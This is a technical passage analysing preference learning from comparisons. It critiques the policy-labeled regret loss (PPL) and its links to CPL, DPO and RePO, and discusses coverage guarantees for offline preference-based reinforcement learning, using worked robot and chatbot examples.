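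A policy label can't correct this mistake. The episode ends with the payout, with no decisions left to make, so the gamble is worth 60 whichever policy takes it. Even if one policy took every gamble in the data and another took every safe action, the regret of each action would be the same as if a single policy had taken both.

Two other changes would help. Raters could judge the average result of an action instead of the result they happened to see. The safe action would then score 10 more than the gamble in every pair and, on the same scale as at the fork, would win 73% of comparisons. Or the algorithm could fit a reward to each payout and do the averaging itself. It could get the gamble's 60% success rate from the recorded trajectories, and the value of each payout from the raters' choices, as long as raters make mistakes at the rates the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

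Cho and colleagues nevertheless present chance as a central reason for policy labels. They argue that language model researchers can usually ignore it, because the prompt and response fully determine the next state, but that other tasks involve random events. In those tasks, a poor policy may occasionally reach a good state and an optimal policy a bad one, so an algorithm could mistake bad luck for a bad policy.

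Their remedy doesn't address the effect of luck on raters. Behaviour-policy regret contains Q^π, which averages over everything that might happen after an action, so a rater who judges by it gives the gamble the same score whether it wins or loses. If raters do reward lucky outcomes, behaviour-policy regret is the wrong description of how they judge, and knowing the policy doesn't fix that.

An algorithm also doesn't need policy labels to separate mistakes from luck inside a clip, because the clip records the robot's actions. If robots often take the same action in the same state and get different results, the cause is chance. If one robot closes its gripper and another opens it, the difference is in their actions. The algorithm needs enough examples of each action to estimate how often each result occurs. It can't observe how the policy would have behaved after the clip ended.

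Cho and colleagues also write that when choices conflict, the model wrongly treats differences between policies as randomness, which distorts the MDP it learns. This can't literally happen in the method of Hejna and colleagues, which doesn't estimate how the environment behaves. Instead, conflicting choices reduce that method's estimate of the gap between the scores, just as more mistakes by the rater would.

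Likelihood mismatch can arise without a random environment, as it does in the fork. Each action there has only one possible result, and the mismatch comes entirely from what the two policies do later. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* correctly concedes that mismatch from uncertain transitions doesn't arise when a language model reasons, because each new state is just the previous text plus the next output. Mismatch from different continuations can still arise, though. A strong model might complete a half-written proof that a weak model would spoil, so a rater who knew which model was writing could judge the same half-proof differently.

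### When the trajectory is complete

If a clip shows the whole trajectory, nothing after it has to be guessed, so the three scores should be easier to compare. A short calculation shows how they differ. It uses only Cho and colleagues' definition of regret, though the calculation itself is not theirs. Assume that the environment is deterministic and that there is no discounting. A trajectory visits states s₀ to s_{T−1}, collects a reward r_t at each step and ends after T steps in s_T, where all values are 0.

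The optimal advantage is the reward after potential shaping with Φ = V\*, so the values at all the intermediate states cancel. Adding up the optimal advantages gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)\right]=G-V^*(s_0)$$

where G is the total reward. If both trajectories start in the same state, V\*(s₀) cancels as well when a rater compares them. Optimal advantage then predicts exactly the same choices as partial return.

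For behaviour-policy regret, the future value depends on the policy: Q^π(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V^π(s_{t+1}). The values no longer cancel, and the sum becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)\right]=G-V^*(s_0)-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left[V^*(s_t)-V^\pi(s_t)\right]$$

The last sum penalises the policy at every intermediate state by how much worse it would do on average from that state than an optimal policy would. This average includes what the policy might have done as well as what the trajectory shows it did.

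Suppose the block task has four steps: grasp, lift, carry and place. The poor controller usually fails because it opens the gripper 80% of the time at the carry step. This time it holds on and places the block. The skilled controller makes the same moves, so the two videos are identical.

Partial return and optimal advantage both predict that the rater will choose at random. Behaviour-policy regret gives the skilled controller's trajectory a score of 0. It penalises the poor controller by 0.8 for the state after the grasp and by another 0.8 for the state after the lift, when the controller was still likely to drop the block. There is no penalty after the carry, because the risk of dropping the block has passed. The total is −1.6, so the model predicts that the rater will prefer the skilled controller's video with probability 0.83, even though the videos are identical.

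A rater might have such a preference if the real task is to judge the controllers. Someone who knows that a controller drops most blocks wouldn't approve it because of one success. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* defends regret along these lines. It argues that people often prefer a decision that would have gone well in all the plausible alternatives over one that had a higher payoff but would have gone badly if events had unfolded slightly differently.

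Even a rater who cares about reliability would probably not weigh it as the formula does, because the formula's penalty depends on when the risk occurs. If the poor controller runs the same 80% risk at the final step instead, it incurs three penalties, totalling −2.4. If it runs the risk at the first step, it incurs none, because the danger has passed by the first intermediate state. All three versions of the controller succeed one time in five, so the rater would presumably judge them alike.

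A similar distortion affects mistakes that really happen. If a policy always behaves the same way, V^π at each state is the reward that the trajectory goes on to collect. The score then counts the loss from a mistake at the last of four steps four times, because that loss also counts against each earlier step, but it counts an equally large loss at the first step only once. Partial return counts each mistake once, wherever it occurs.

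The calculation applies directly to chatbots when raters compare complete answers to the same prompt. If a developer treats the whole answer as one action, there are no intermediate states, so all three scores predict the same choices. If the developer divides the same answer into 100 steps, behaviour-policy regret can add up to 99 penalties. The raters read the same text in both cases, so the division alone determines whether the algorithm requires information about which model wrote the answer.

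## Theory: a training loss that uses the policy label

Scoring clips by behaviour-policy regret requires V\* and Q^π, but the reward needed to calculate them is unknown. Cho and colleagues solve this by rewriting regret in terms of the action probabilities of the policy being trained and those in the policy label. Their method, Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL), extends Hejna and colleagues' direct training method, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which rewrites optimal advantage in terms of action probabilities.

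### Contrastive Preference Learning

Both methods use the bonus for varied actions, weighted by α, which defines *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning. With this bonus, the optimal policy's probabilities reveal how good each action is:

$$Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

If α is 0.1, an action that the optimal policy takes half the time has an optimal advantage of −0.07, and one that it takes once in a hundred times has an optimal advantage of −0.46. Hejna and colleagues put the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula and replace the unknown π\* with π_θ, the policy being trained. With + marking the preferred segment and − the rejected one, the loss is

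$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) \;-\; \lambda\,\alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)\right)\right]$$

The theory sets λ to 1. A pair's *gap*, z, is the expression inside σ. Each pair affects training in proportion to its gradient weight, σ(−z). This weight is 0.50 when the gap is 0, meaning the policy favours neither segment, and 0.05 when the gap is 3.

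Hejna and colleagues prove that this loss recovers the optimal policy given unlimited comparisons from raters who judge by optimal advantage. With less data, the learned policy is still the optimal policy for some reward, though perhaps not the raters'.

When λ is 1, a policy trained on a finite dataset can make the recorded actions in both clips less likely without changing the gap. Setting λ below 1 prevents this. If λ is 0.5 and the total log-probability of each clip falls by 10, the gap falls by 5α, so the loss rises.

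The drawback is that the loss no longer matches the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose α is 0.1 and two identical clips each have a total log-probability of −10. Under Bradley-Terry, each clip should have a 0.5 probability of being preferred, but with λ at 0.5 the loss gives the clip marked as preferred a probability of only 0.38. Training can raise that probability by making the actions in both clips more likely, so λ adds some imitation of the recorded behaviour, whichever clip the rater chose. Cho and colleagues use λ = 0.5 for both CPL and PPL in their offline experiments.

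### The Policy Deviation Theorem

To go from optimal advantage to behaviour-policy regret, an algorithm needs the difference between Q\* and Q^π. Both include the same immediate reward, so they differ only in the value of the next state s′:

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s') - V^\pi(s')\right]$$

The value of π at s′ is the average of Q^π(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′) over the actions π would take. The optimal value V\*(s′) equals Q\*(s′,a′) − α log π\*(a′|s′) for every action, so averaging over π's actions leaves it unchanged. Subtracting one average from the other gives

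$$V^*(s') - V^\pi(s') = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[Q^*(s',a') - Q^\pi(s',a')\right] + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s')\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s')\right)$$

The first term on the right is the original difference, one step later. Expanding it in the same way at every later step leaves only KL divergences:

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) = \alpha\,\bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*; s,a), \qquad \bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*; s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{l \ge 1} \gamma^l D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s_l)\right)\right]$$

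Here s_l is the state l steps after the action. This result is the Policy Deviation Theorem (Theorem 3.4) of Cho and colleagues. They prove it by showing that an operator has only one fixed point, which requires γ to be below 1. They set γ to 1 in their experiments, but the derivation above still works in that case as long as every episode ends.

We can check this with the poor block controller. At the carry step it opens the gripper 80% of the time, and opening it loses a reward of 1. If α is 0.2, the optimal policy opens the gripper 0.7% of the time, because even an optimal policy varies its actions a little in this setting. The KL divergence between the two policies at that step is 3.51, and multiplying by α gives a loss of 0.70. The loss was 0.8 without the bonus, and it is smaller here because the poor controller receives 0.1 for being unpredictable.

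Negative regret is the optimal advantage minus the difference between Q\* and Q^π, so

$$Q^\pi(s,a) - V^*(s) = \alpha\left[\log \pi^*(a \mid s) - \bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*; s,a)\right]$$

The first term is CPL's score. The second is a penalty for how much the behaviour policy's later actions would differ from the optimal policy's. The formula contains no reward, and the unknown state function β from Lemma 3.2 cancels out.

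### The PPL loss

Cho and colleagues again replace π\* with the policy being trained. Let π⁺ and π⁻ be the policies that generated the preferred and rejected segments. The loss is −log σ(z), averaged over pairs, with the gap

$$z = \alpha \sum_t \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+)}{\pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)} - \bar D(\pi^+\|\,\pi_\theta; s_t^+, a_t^+) + \bar D(\pi^-\|\,\pi_\theta; s_t^-, a_t^-)\right]$$

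The last two terms, called *contrastive KL regularization*, move the trained policy towards the policy that produced the preferred segment and away from the one that produced the rejected segment.

This loss can lead to the right choice at the fork, where unlabelled data led an algorithm to choose the wrong direction. Suppose α and γ are 1 and the expert is the optimal policy in the maximum-entropy sense. Left wins 73% of comparisons between the expert's clips, so the gap for those clips should be 1. The KL terms are zero once π_θ matches the expert, so π_θ must go left with probability 0.73. Left wins only 27% of comparisons between the poor policy's clips, so the gap for those should be −1. The penalty for the poor policy's later wrong turn must account for the difference of 2, and it does so when π_θ takes that turn with probability 0.14.

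The trained policy therefore goes left and usually avoids the wrong turn, even though no clip shows that turn. But the algorithm needs information about how the poor policy behaves there, and a label that holds only the probabilities of the actions in the clip doesn't include it.

### Estimating the penalty from the clip

Computing the exact penalty would require running π⁺ or π⁻ from every step of every segment until the episode ends. Cho and colleagues consider this too expensive and make three changes. They look only L steps ahead without discounting, divide the sum by L, and use the rest of the recorded segment as the only sample of what the behaviour policy would do. The two KL terms then become

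$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[-\log\frac{\pi^+(a_{t+l}^+ \mid s_{t+l}^+)}{\pi_\theta(a_{t+l}^+ \mid s_{t+l}^+)} + \log\frac{\pi^-(a_{t+l}^- \mid s_{t+l}^-)}{\pi_\theta(a_{t+l}^- \mid s_{t+l}^-)}\right]$$

A KL divergence is the average of such a log-ratio over the actions a policy might take. The recorded action is one draw from that policy, so its log-ratio is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the divergence. The loss is still biased, because it applies log σ to this estimate, and the average of a curved function generally differs from the function of the average. Dividing by L also makes the penalty much smaller than the theorem requires. With L = 10, the poor controller's expected penalty for the carry step falls from 0.70 to 0.07.

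The estimate also removes the information the algorithm needed to choose correctly at the fork. Each clip there ends just after the choice, so it contains no later steps to reuse. The estimated penalty is therefore zero, the loss becomes the same as CPL's, and the algorithm turns right again. Longer clips reduce this problem, and Cho and colleagues use 64-step clips in their offline experiments. But what a policy does after a clip ends still has no effect, unless the algorithm can read further into the stored trajectory.

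This estimate has the opposite sign in Cho and colleagues' conference slides, which contradicts the exact formula on the same slide. The paper's sign is correct. With the slides' sign, the trained policy's log-probabilities would cancel for every action after the first L in a clip, so the policy would learn nothing from those actions. The slides' sign is probably a misprint, since their formula for pseudo-labels has the right sign.

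### What the label changes

The generators' probabilities are fixed numbers that training can't change. We can therefore separate them from the rest of the estimate, a calculation that Cho and colleagues don't make. Number the steps in a clip from 0. The log-probability of the action at step j counts once for its own step, and 1/L more for each of up to L earlier steps that look ahead to it. Its extra weight is w_j = min(j, L)/L, so the gap becomes

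$$z = \alpha \sum_j (1 + w_j)\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_j^+ \mid s_j^+) - \log \pi_\theta(a_j^- \mid s_j^-)\right] + m$$

$$m = -\,\alpha \sum_j w_j\left[\log \pi^+(a_j^+ \mid s_j^+) - \log \pi^-(a_j^- \mid s_j^-)\right]$$

The policy label appears only in m, a fixed margin for each pair. This assumes that λ = 1 and counts only actions inside the clip. The weights near the end of a clip depend on how the code handles steps whose lookahead extends past the clip.

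Suppose the preferred clip's actions have a total log-probability, weighted by w_j, of −20 under the policy that generated them, and the rejected clip's actions have −5 under theirs. If α is 0.1, the margin is +1.5, which reduces the gradient weight from 0.50 to 0.18 for a pair on which the trained policy is undecided. If the two totals were swapped, the margin would be −1.5 and the weight 0.82. In both cases, the gradient makes the preferred clip's actions more likely relative to the rejected clip's.

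The margin can still change what the policy ends up learning if raters disagree about a pair. If one clip wins 73% of its comparisons with another, the loss is lowest when z is 1. Without a margin, the policy's own gap has to be 1, but a margin of +1.5 in favour of the clip that usually wins changes the required gap to −0.5, so the policy learns to favour the actions in the other clip.

This margin depends on how predictable the two generators were, not directly on their skill. If a skilled controller and a poor one each gave their recorded actions a probability of 0.9, and the clips are equally long, the margin is zero. Training with the sampled estimate can still reveal that the poor controller acted badly, but only through the recorded actions, which unlabelled data also contain.

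The margin can carry very little information, as in Cho and colleagues' online experiments. Every clip there comes from a recent version of the trained policy, and all versions add random noise from the same distribution to their preferred action. The probability of a recorded action then depends only on how large the noise was at that step. With the sampled estimate, the margin would average zero over randomly chosen clips, even if one version was much better than another. Subtracting the margin can still make the estimate less noisy, because the same random noise also affects the trained policy's log-probabilities.

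### Using all the generator's action probabilities

In Appendix D, Cho and colleagues give a different loss. It still uses the later recorded states, but at each state it computes the full KL divergence, using every action the generator might have taken. With this loss, the policy label can change the direction of training as well as the weight of each pair.

Suppose a clip shows the poor controller holding on to the block at the carry step, and a rater prefers this clip. The sampled estimate makes holding on more likely. The full KL also makes opening the gripper more likely, because the generator does that 80% of the time. If the carry step is at least L steps into the clip, the terms for this step are, apart from a constant,

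$$\log \pi_\theta(\text{hold}) + 0.2 \log \pi_\theta(\text{hold}) + 0.8 \log \pi_\theta(\text{open})$$

On their own, these terms are highest when the policy holds on 60% of the time. With the sampled estimate, they would be highest when it always holds on. A rater who judged by regret would rarely prefer this clip, because the controller was likely to drop the block. A rater who liked the successful result might often prefer it, and the full KL would then train the policy to copy some of the controller's tendency to drop the block.

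Cho and colleagues show this imitation explicitly in Corollary 3.6. They take only the preferred segments, use negative regret as the reward, and add the bonus for varied actions. The log-probability of the recorded action cancels, and training minimises the KL divergence from the policies that generated the preferred segments to the trained policy. They describe this as combining these behaviour policies.

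The experiments seem to use the full KL. Appendix D gives the CPL and PPL losses with the weight λ used in the offline experiments, and its PPL loss contains the full KL. The full KL would also be easy to compute, since the trained policy is a Gaussian with a fixed spread and the KL divergence between two Gaussians has a simple formula. However, the main text presents the sampled estimate as the practical version, and the pseudocode requires only the probability of each recorded action. The lists of experiment settings don't show which version was used.

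### Pseudo-labels

If nobody recorded the behaviour policy, Cho and colleagues assume that it always took the observed actions. The log of a probability of 1 is zero, so the margin m disappears. The full KL gives the same loss, because the assumed policy never takes any other action. For continuous actions such as a robot's movements, the assumed policy has an infinite probability density at the observed action, but this term doesn't depend on the trained policy, so the algorithm can drop it. What remains is

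$$z = \alpha \sum_j \left(1 + \frac{\min(j,L)}{L}\right)\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_j^+ \mid s_j^+) - \log \pi_\theta(a_j^- \mid s_j^-)\right]$$

This loss is CPL with more weight on later actions. With L = 10, the first action has weight 1, the sixth has 1.5, and every action from the eleventh on has 2. The average weight over a 64-step clip is 1.91, so the loss is close to CPL with α doubled, except for the first few actions.

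Nothing in the formula depends on the behaviour policy, so if training with pseudo-labels beats CPL, the cause must be this change in weights. A researcher could test that by giving CPL the same weights. Comparing true labels with pseudo-labels is a better test of policy information. With the sampled estimate, this comparison would isolate the effect of the margin, and with the full KL it would also include the effect of imitating the generator.

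### Are CPL and DPO special cases?

Cho and colleagues write that PPL fully reduces to CPL when L = 0. The formula is undefined there because the estimate divides by L, but dropping the look-ahead terms does leave CPL's loss. They also connect CPL to the assumption that the optimal policy generated all the preferred segments. In the exact loss, the KL terms vanish for every pair if both labels are the policy being trained. If both labels are a fixed optimal policy, the terms vanish only once the trained policy matches it.

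Their second claim is that PPL recovers the original DPO loss if the reference policy generated both segments. This doesn't follow from their formula. When a whole answer is one action, there are no later steps, so the label drops out and the gap is

$$z = \alpha\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

DPO also subtracts the same difference for the reference policy. The two gaps differ whenever the reference policy gives the two answers different probabilities. For example, if it makes the preferred answer ten times as likely as the rejected one and π_θ still equals it, DPO's gap is 0 and PPL's is 2.3α.

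With several steps, the sampled estimate contains the reference policy's probabilities, but in different proportions from DPO. An action at least L steps into a clip contributes 2 log π_θ − log π_ref to PPL's gap and log π_θ − log π_ref to DPO's. PPL starts from a bonus for varied actions and DPO from a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and setting the label equal to π_ref doesn't turn the bonus into the penalty.

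### A version for language models

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* derives its method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), from DPO's penalty instead. The constant α now sets the strength of the KL penalty, as β does in DPO. The derivation is the same, except that log(π\*/π_ref) replaces log π\* in the score for the current action, while the KL divergence from the behaviour policy to the optimal policy stays the same.

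Let c_t be the prompt plus everything written before step t, y_t what the model writes at that step, and μ the model that generated the answer. RePO's negative regret is

$$Q^\mu(c_t,y_t) - V^*(c_t) = \alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)} - \bar D(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*; c_t,y_t)\right]$$

The practical version looks ahead to the end of the answer and averages over the remaining steps. For an answer of T steps, the score is

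$$S(y) = \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)} + \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{t+l} \mid c_{t+l})}{\mu(y_{t+l} \mid c_{t+l})}\right]$$

The second part is zero at the last step because nothing remains to average. The loss is −log σ(S(y_w) − S(y_l)). The pseudo-label version, RePO_det, sets μ to 1 everywhere, so the inner sum contains only log π_θ.

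If the whole answer is one action, this gives exactly DPO, because no later steps remain and the label drops out, whichever model wrote the answer. The paper also argues that DPO implicitly treats the policy being trained as the generator. This is correct, because replacing μ with π_θ makes the second part zero and leaves DPO's loss summed over steps. Cho and colleagues instead named the reference policy as the generator. The two conditions agree only at the start of training, when π_θ still equals π_ref.

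With or without a policy label, the averages in RePO put much more weight on the end of an answer. The last step appears in the average for every earlier step, and those averages contain fewer steps as the answer goes on. In a 100-step answer, log π_θ has a weight of 1 at the first step, about 1.7 at the middle step and 6.2 at the last. The last steps of a maths answer usually contain the final result, so the loss emphasises the part that determines whether the answer is correct.

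The label again adds only a fixed margin to the sampled score. The researchers store the log-probability of each token (a word or part of a word) under the model that wrote it. These values are enough to compute the sampled score, but the full KL also needs the probabilities of the tokens the model could have written instead. In these experiments, knowing the generator can therefore change how much a pair counts in training, but it gives the trained model no information about what else the generator might have written.

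This margin can matter more for language models than for robots, because answers differ in length. Suppose training has just begun, so π_θ equals π_ref, and α is 1. One answer has 100 tokens, the other has 200, and every token has a log-probability of −0.2. The first part of the score is zero for both answers. Under RePO_det, the second part is about −20 for the short answer and −40 for the long one, so the short answer scores about 20 higher. The pair therefore has almost no effect on training if the rater prefers the short answer, but has a gradient weight of nearly 1 if the rater prefers the long one.

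True labels remove this difference if the generator gave the tokens similar probabilities, because log μ then cancels log π_θ. The labels can therefore reduce a bias towards one answer length even if the rater never considered which model wrote the answers.

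## Theory: what stays missing when the policy is known

A policy label identifies which policy produced the recorded behaviour. It doesn't show how good unrecorded behaviour would be, how much better one answer is than another, or whether different raters want the same thing. An algorithm may need any of this information to find a good policy.

### Behaviour the data never show

A robot can pick up a block from above, from the side, or by scooping it against a wall. Every clip in its dataset shows one of the first two methods, and raters prefer the grasp from above in 73% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that grasp scores 1 more than the grasp from the side. A reward model fits these choices equally well whether it gives scooping a score of −10 or +10, because no pair includes scooping. Policy labels could show that neither of the controllers that produced the clips ever scoops. The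 developer would then know that the data lacks scooping, but not whether scooping works.

*Coverage* is how well the data include the behaviour that a good policy would show. A common measure compares how often a policy π and the behaviour policy μ take each action:

$$C(\pi) = \text{largest value of }\; \frac{p_\pi(h,s,a)}{p_\mu(h,s,a)}$$

Here p_π(h,s,a) is the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and C(π) is the highest ratio over all steps, states and actions. A low ratio means good coverage. The poor block controller holds on at the carry step 20% of the time, and an optimal policy always does, so the ratio is 1/0.2 = 5. Data from the poor controller alone therefore cover the optimal policy reasonably well. At the fork, the poor policy always takes the wrong turn after going left, so its data never include the correct turn and the ratio is infinite.

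The behaviour policy matters here even if raters ignore it, because it determines which comparisons are collected. In Cho and colleagues' argument, it affects what each comparison means.

Generalisation can make up for some missing behaviour. Suppose an answer's reward is one number for being correct plus another for being short. A model can learn both numbers from a dataset with long correct answers, long wrong answers and short wrong answers, so it can rank short correct answers without having seen any. This works only if the reward has this additive form.

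### Guarantees for a fixed dataset

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) handles poor coverage with pessimism. Its algorithm finds the reward that makes the raters' choices most probable, and keeps it along with every other reward that fits nearly as well. It then scores each policy using whichever of these rewards is least favourable to it, and returns the policy with the highest score. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the score measures how much a policy improves on a reference set of trajectories, normally taken from the data.

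In the block example, the rewards the algorithm keeps include the one that gives scooping −10, so the robot won't scoop even if scooping is the best method. Zhan and colleagues guarantee that the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N pairs. The guarantee requires that raters judge whole trajectories by their total reward and that the set of candidate rewards contain the true one, but it doesn't require policy labels.

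They also prove a version for raters who compare two actions in the same state by optimal advantage. This version requires the data to cover the states an optimal policy visits and the actions it takes there, and one of the two compared actions must range over all the alternatives. Near-ties between the best action and the others must also be rare. The algorithm again needs no policy label, but the proof doesn't extend to raters who judge by behaviour-policy regret.

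For whole trajectories, their general result measures coverage by the probability of each complete trajectory, which can be very demanding. Suppose a robot passes through ten rooms and must choose between two doors in each. If the behaviour policy picks doors at random, it takes the correct door half the time in each room, so the ratio for single steps is 2. But it takes the correct door in all ten rooms only once in 1,024 attempts, so the ratio for whole trajectories is 1,024.

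Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a guarantee that depends only on the ratio for single steps. They consider tasks of exactly H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. One behaviour policy generates both trajectories in every pair, and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with the difference in total reward multiplied by a constant k. The candidate rewards must include the true one, and the candidate value functions must be rich enough to represent the values that the algorithm computes under any candidate reward. With n pairs and enough training iterations, the learned policy π̂ then satisfies

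$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{\alpha_C}}\left[H^2\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{c_C\, H\, C(\pi^*)}{n}}\right]\right)$$

J is a policy's expected total reward, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the bound. If the coverage ratio is 5 instead of 1, the same bound requires five times as many pairs. The constants α_C and c_C depend on k and H.

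The central step in the proof explains why single-step coverage can be enough. Let e(τ) be the error in the estimated total reward of a trajectory τ. If the estimate fits the comparisons well, any two trajectories from the data have similar errors, so e varies little across the data. Ren and Xie then use the inequality

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e]\right)^2 \le H\, C(\pi)\, \mathrm{Var}_{\mu}(e)$$

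The left side is the squared error in the estimate of how much π improves on μ. Suppose a task has 100 rooms, and the estimated reward is 0.01 too high for one door in each room and 0.01 too low for the other. Under random choices most of these errors cancel, and e has a standard deviation of 0.1. A policy that always picks the overestimated doors has an error of 1, within the inequality's limit of 1.41. If every trajectory has the same error, the variance is zero, so the comparisons don't reveal it, but it can't change which policy looks best.

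Ren and Xie say the bound has the same leading H² as their bound for numerical outcomes, up to constants of the preference model, but those constants can be very large. In their formula, 1/α_C grows exponentially with kH, because a rater who compares very different trajectories almost never errs and so reveals little about the size of the gap. For ten steps and k = 1, the factor in front of the bracket is about 210, which multiplies the required number of pairs by about 44,000. A noisier rater with k = 0.24 reduces the factor to about 21, the lowest possible for ten steps. Even with the best k, the factor grows in proportion to H, so the whole bound grows at least as fast as H³. The number of pairs in Zhan and colleagues' result also grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. These are upper limits, so real tasks may need far fewer pairs.

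### Why one behaviour policy matters

Zhan and colleagues also prove that single-step coverage is not enough, which seems to contradict Ren and Xie. The results probably differ because Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution of trajectories, while Ren and Xie assume that every action came from a single policy that depends only on the current state.

A robot passes through two rooms, each with a left and a right door. One controller always goes left and then right, and another always goes right and then left. Each contributes half the trajectories, and raters judge by total reward and split evenly between the two routes. This split fits a world where every left door is worth 1 and every right door 0, but it fits equally well if the values are reversed, since both routes earn 1 either way. The best plan is to go left twice in the first case and right twice in the second, and even unlimited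 comparisons of the two recorded routes can't distinguish the two cases.

In the pooled data, every door appears half the time, so the single-step ratio is only 2. A single policy with these frequencies would choose a door at random in each room and would sometimes go left twice, which the two controllers never do. Ren and Xie's inequality therefore fails for this mixture, although it holds for the single random policy.

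A policy label is useful here, even if it is only a name. Grouping the trajectories by controller shows that neither controller covers either plan that might be best, so a developer would know not to rely on the pooled ratio. But the names wouldn't be enough to tell which plan is better. To find out, the developer could have raters compare a trajectory that goes left twice with one that goes right twice, or collect a reward for each door.

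Some objectives are hard to learn even with a single policy and good single-step coverage. Ren and Xie consider tasks that count as successful only if every step succeeds, as in a proof where one wrong line makes the whole proof invalid. They construct tasks of H steps with a coverage ratio of at most 2 in which any algorithm may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, or about a million for 20 steps. Their theorem covers data that record whether each trajectory succeeded. Comparisons based on success alone can't be easier to learn from, because anyone with those records could generate the comparisons.

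### Coverage in direct preference optimization

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO needs better coverage than RLHF with a separate reward model, even when both start from the same comparisons. The paper treats a whole answer as one action and assumes that the reference policy π_ref generated all the answers.

Suppose π_ref gives two answers, A and B, a probability of almost 0.5 each, and a third answer, C, a probability of one in a million. A dataset of a few thousand pairs will almost certainly not contain C. If A wins 73% of its comparisons with B and the penalty strength β is 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained policy makes A 2.7 times as likely as B. Probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and almost 0 for the three answers achieve this, but so do probabilities of 0.073, 0.027 and 0.9, with which the policy nearly always gives an answer that no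 rater has seen.

The KL penalty is meant to rule out the second policy, whose KL divergence from π_ref is about 12, compared with 0.11 for the first. But measuring this divergence requires sampling from the trained policy, and DPO uses only the stored answers. Reinforcement learning with a reward model does sample from the trained policy, so the samples would produce C and the penalty would apply.

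Song and colleagues prove that DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only with *global coverage*, meaning that the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) stays below a fixed limit for every possible policy π. RLHF with a reward model needs such a limit only for policies within some KL divergence of π_ref. That condition is weaker, but the ratio can still be large. If the KL divergence is limited to 1, an answer that the new policy gives 10% of the time could still be 22,000 times less likely under π_ref.

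Hybrid Preference Optimization keeps the DPO loss for the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on new answers from the trained policy. No rater has to judge the new answers, but the algorithm needs their probabilities under π_ref. The penalty stops the policy from drifting towards C by accident, but if C is the best answer, we can learn that only from a new judgement that includes it.

### When preferences can replace rewards

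Collecting new comparisons gives preferences their best chance of being enough. Pick one trajectory τ₀ as a standard and have a rater compare another trajectory τ with it many times. If τ wins a fraction p of the comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$r(\tau) - r(\tau_0) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A developer can therefore turn comparisons into numerical rewards and give them to any reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates small errors. The unknown r(τ₀) is the same for every trajectory, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The algorithm can also try new behaviour and request comparisons for it. If it explores well, this removes the coverage problem.

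The number of comparisons needed depends on the choice of τ₀. If the true gap is 1, a thousand comparisons estimate it with a standard error of about 0.07. If the gap is 10, the worse trajectory wins only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so it will probably never win in a thousand. Replacing τ₀ with a better trajectory as the policy improves keeps the gaps small.

Under these conditions, learning from preferences is slower than learning from rewards but not fundamentally different, and no step requires knowing which policy produced the trajectory τ. The argument assumes that one consistent rater judges complete trajectories by their total reward and makes mistakes at the rates the model predicts.

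### How much better is the preferred answer?

Error-free choices show only which of two answers is better, not by how much, so they are not enough to identify the best policy when getting a better result in one place means getting a worse one elsewhere.

Suppose a chatbot must answer every question in the same style, either cautious or chatty. The cautious style gives a better answer to a question about a drug dose, the chatty style gives better answers to two casual questions, and raters always prefer the better answer. If the cautious style is better by 10 on the drug question and worse by 1 on each casual question, it is better by 2.7 on average. If every gap is 1, the chatty style is better by 0.33 on average. The raters' comparisons are the same in both cases, so whichever style an algorithm picks will be the worse one on average in one of them.

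More generally, let the cautious style be better by a on a fraction q of prompts and worse by b on the rest. It is the better choice overall if

$$q\,a > (1-q)\,b$$

The raters' choices can be used to determine q but not a/b. Choosing the style that wins most often works if the gaps are similar, but it can be a serious mistake if one style is occasionally dangerous. A policy label doesn't provide a/b either, because it describes how the answers were written, not how much they matter.

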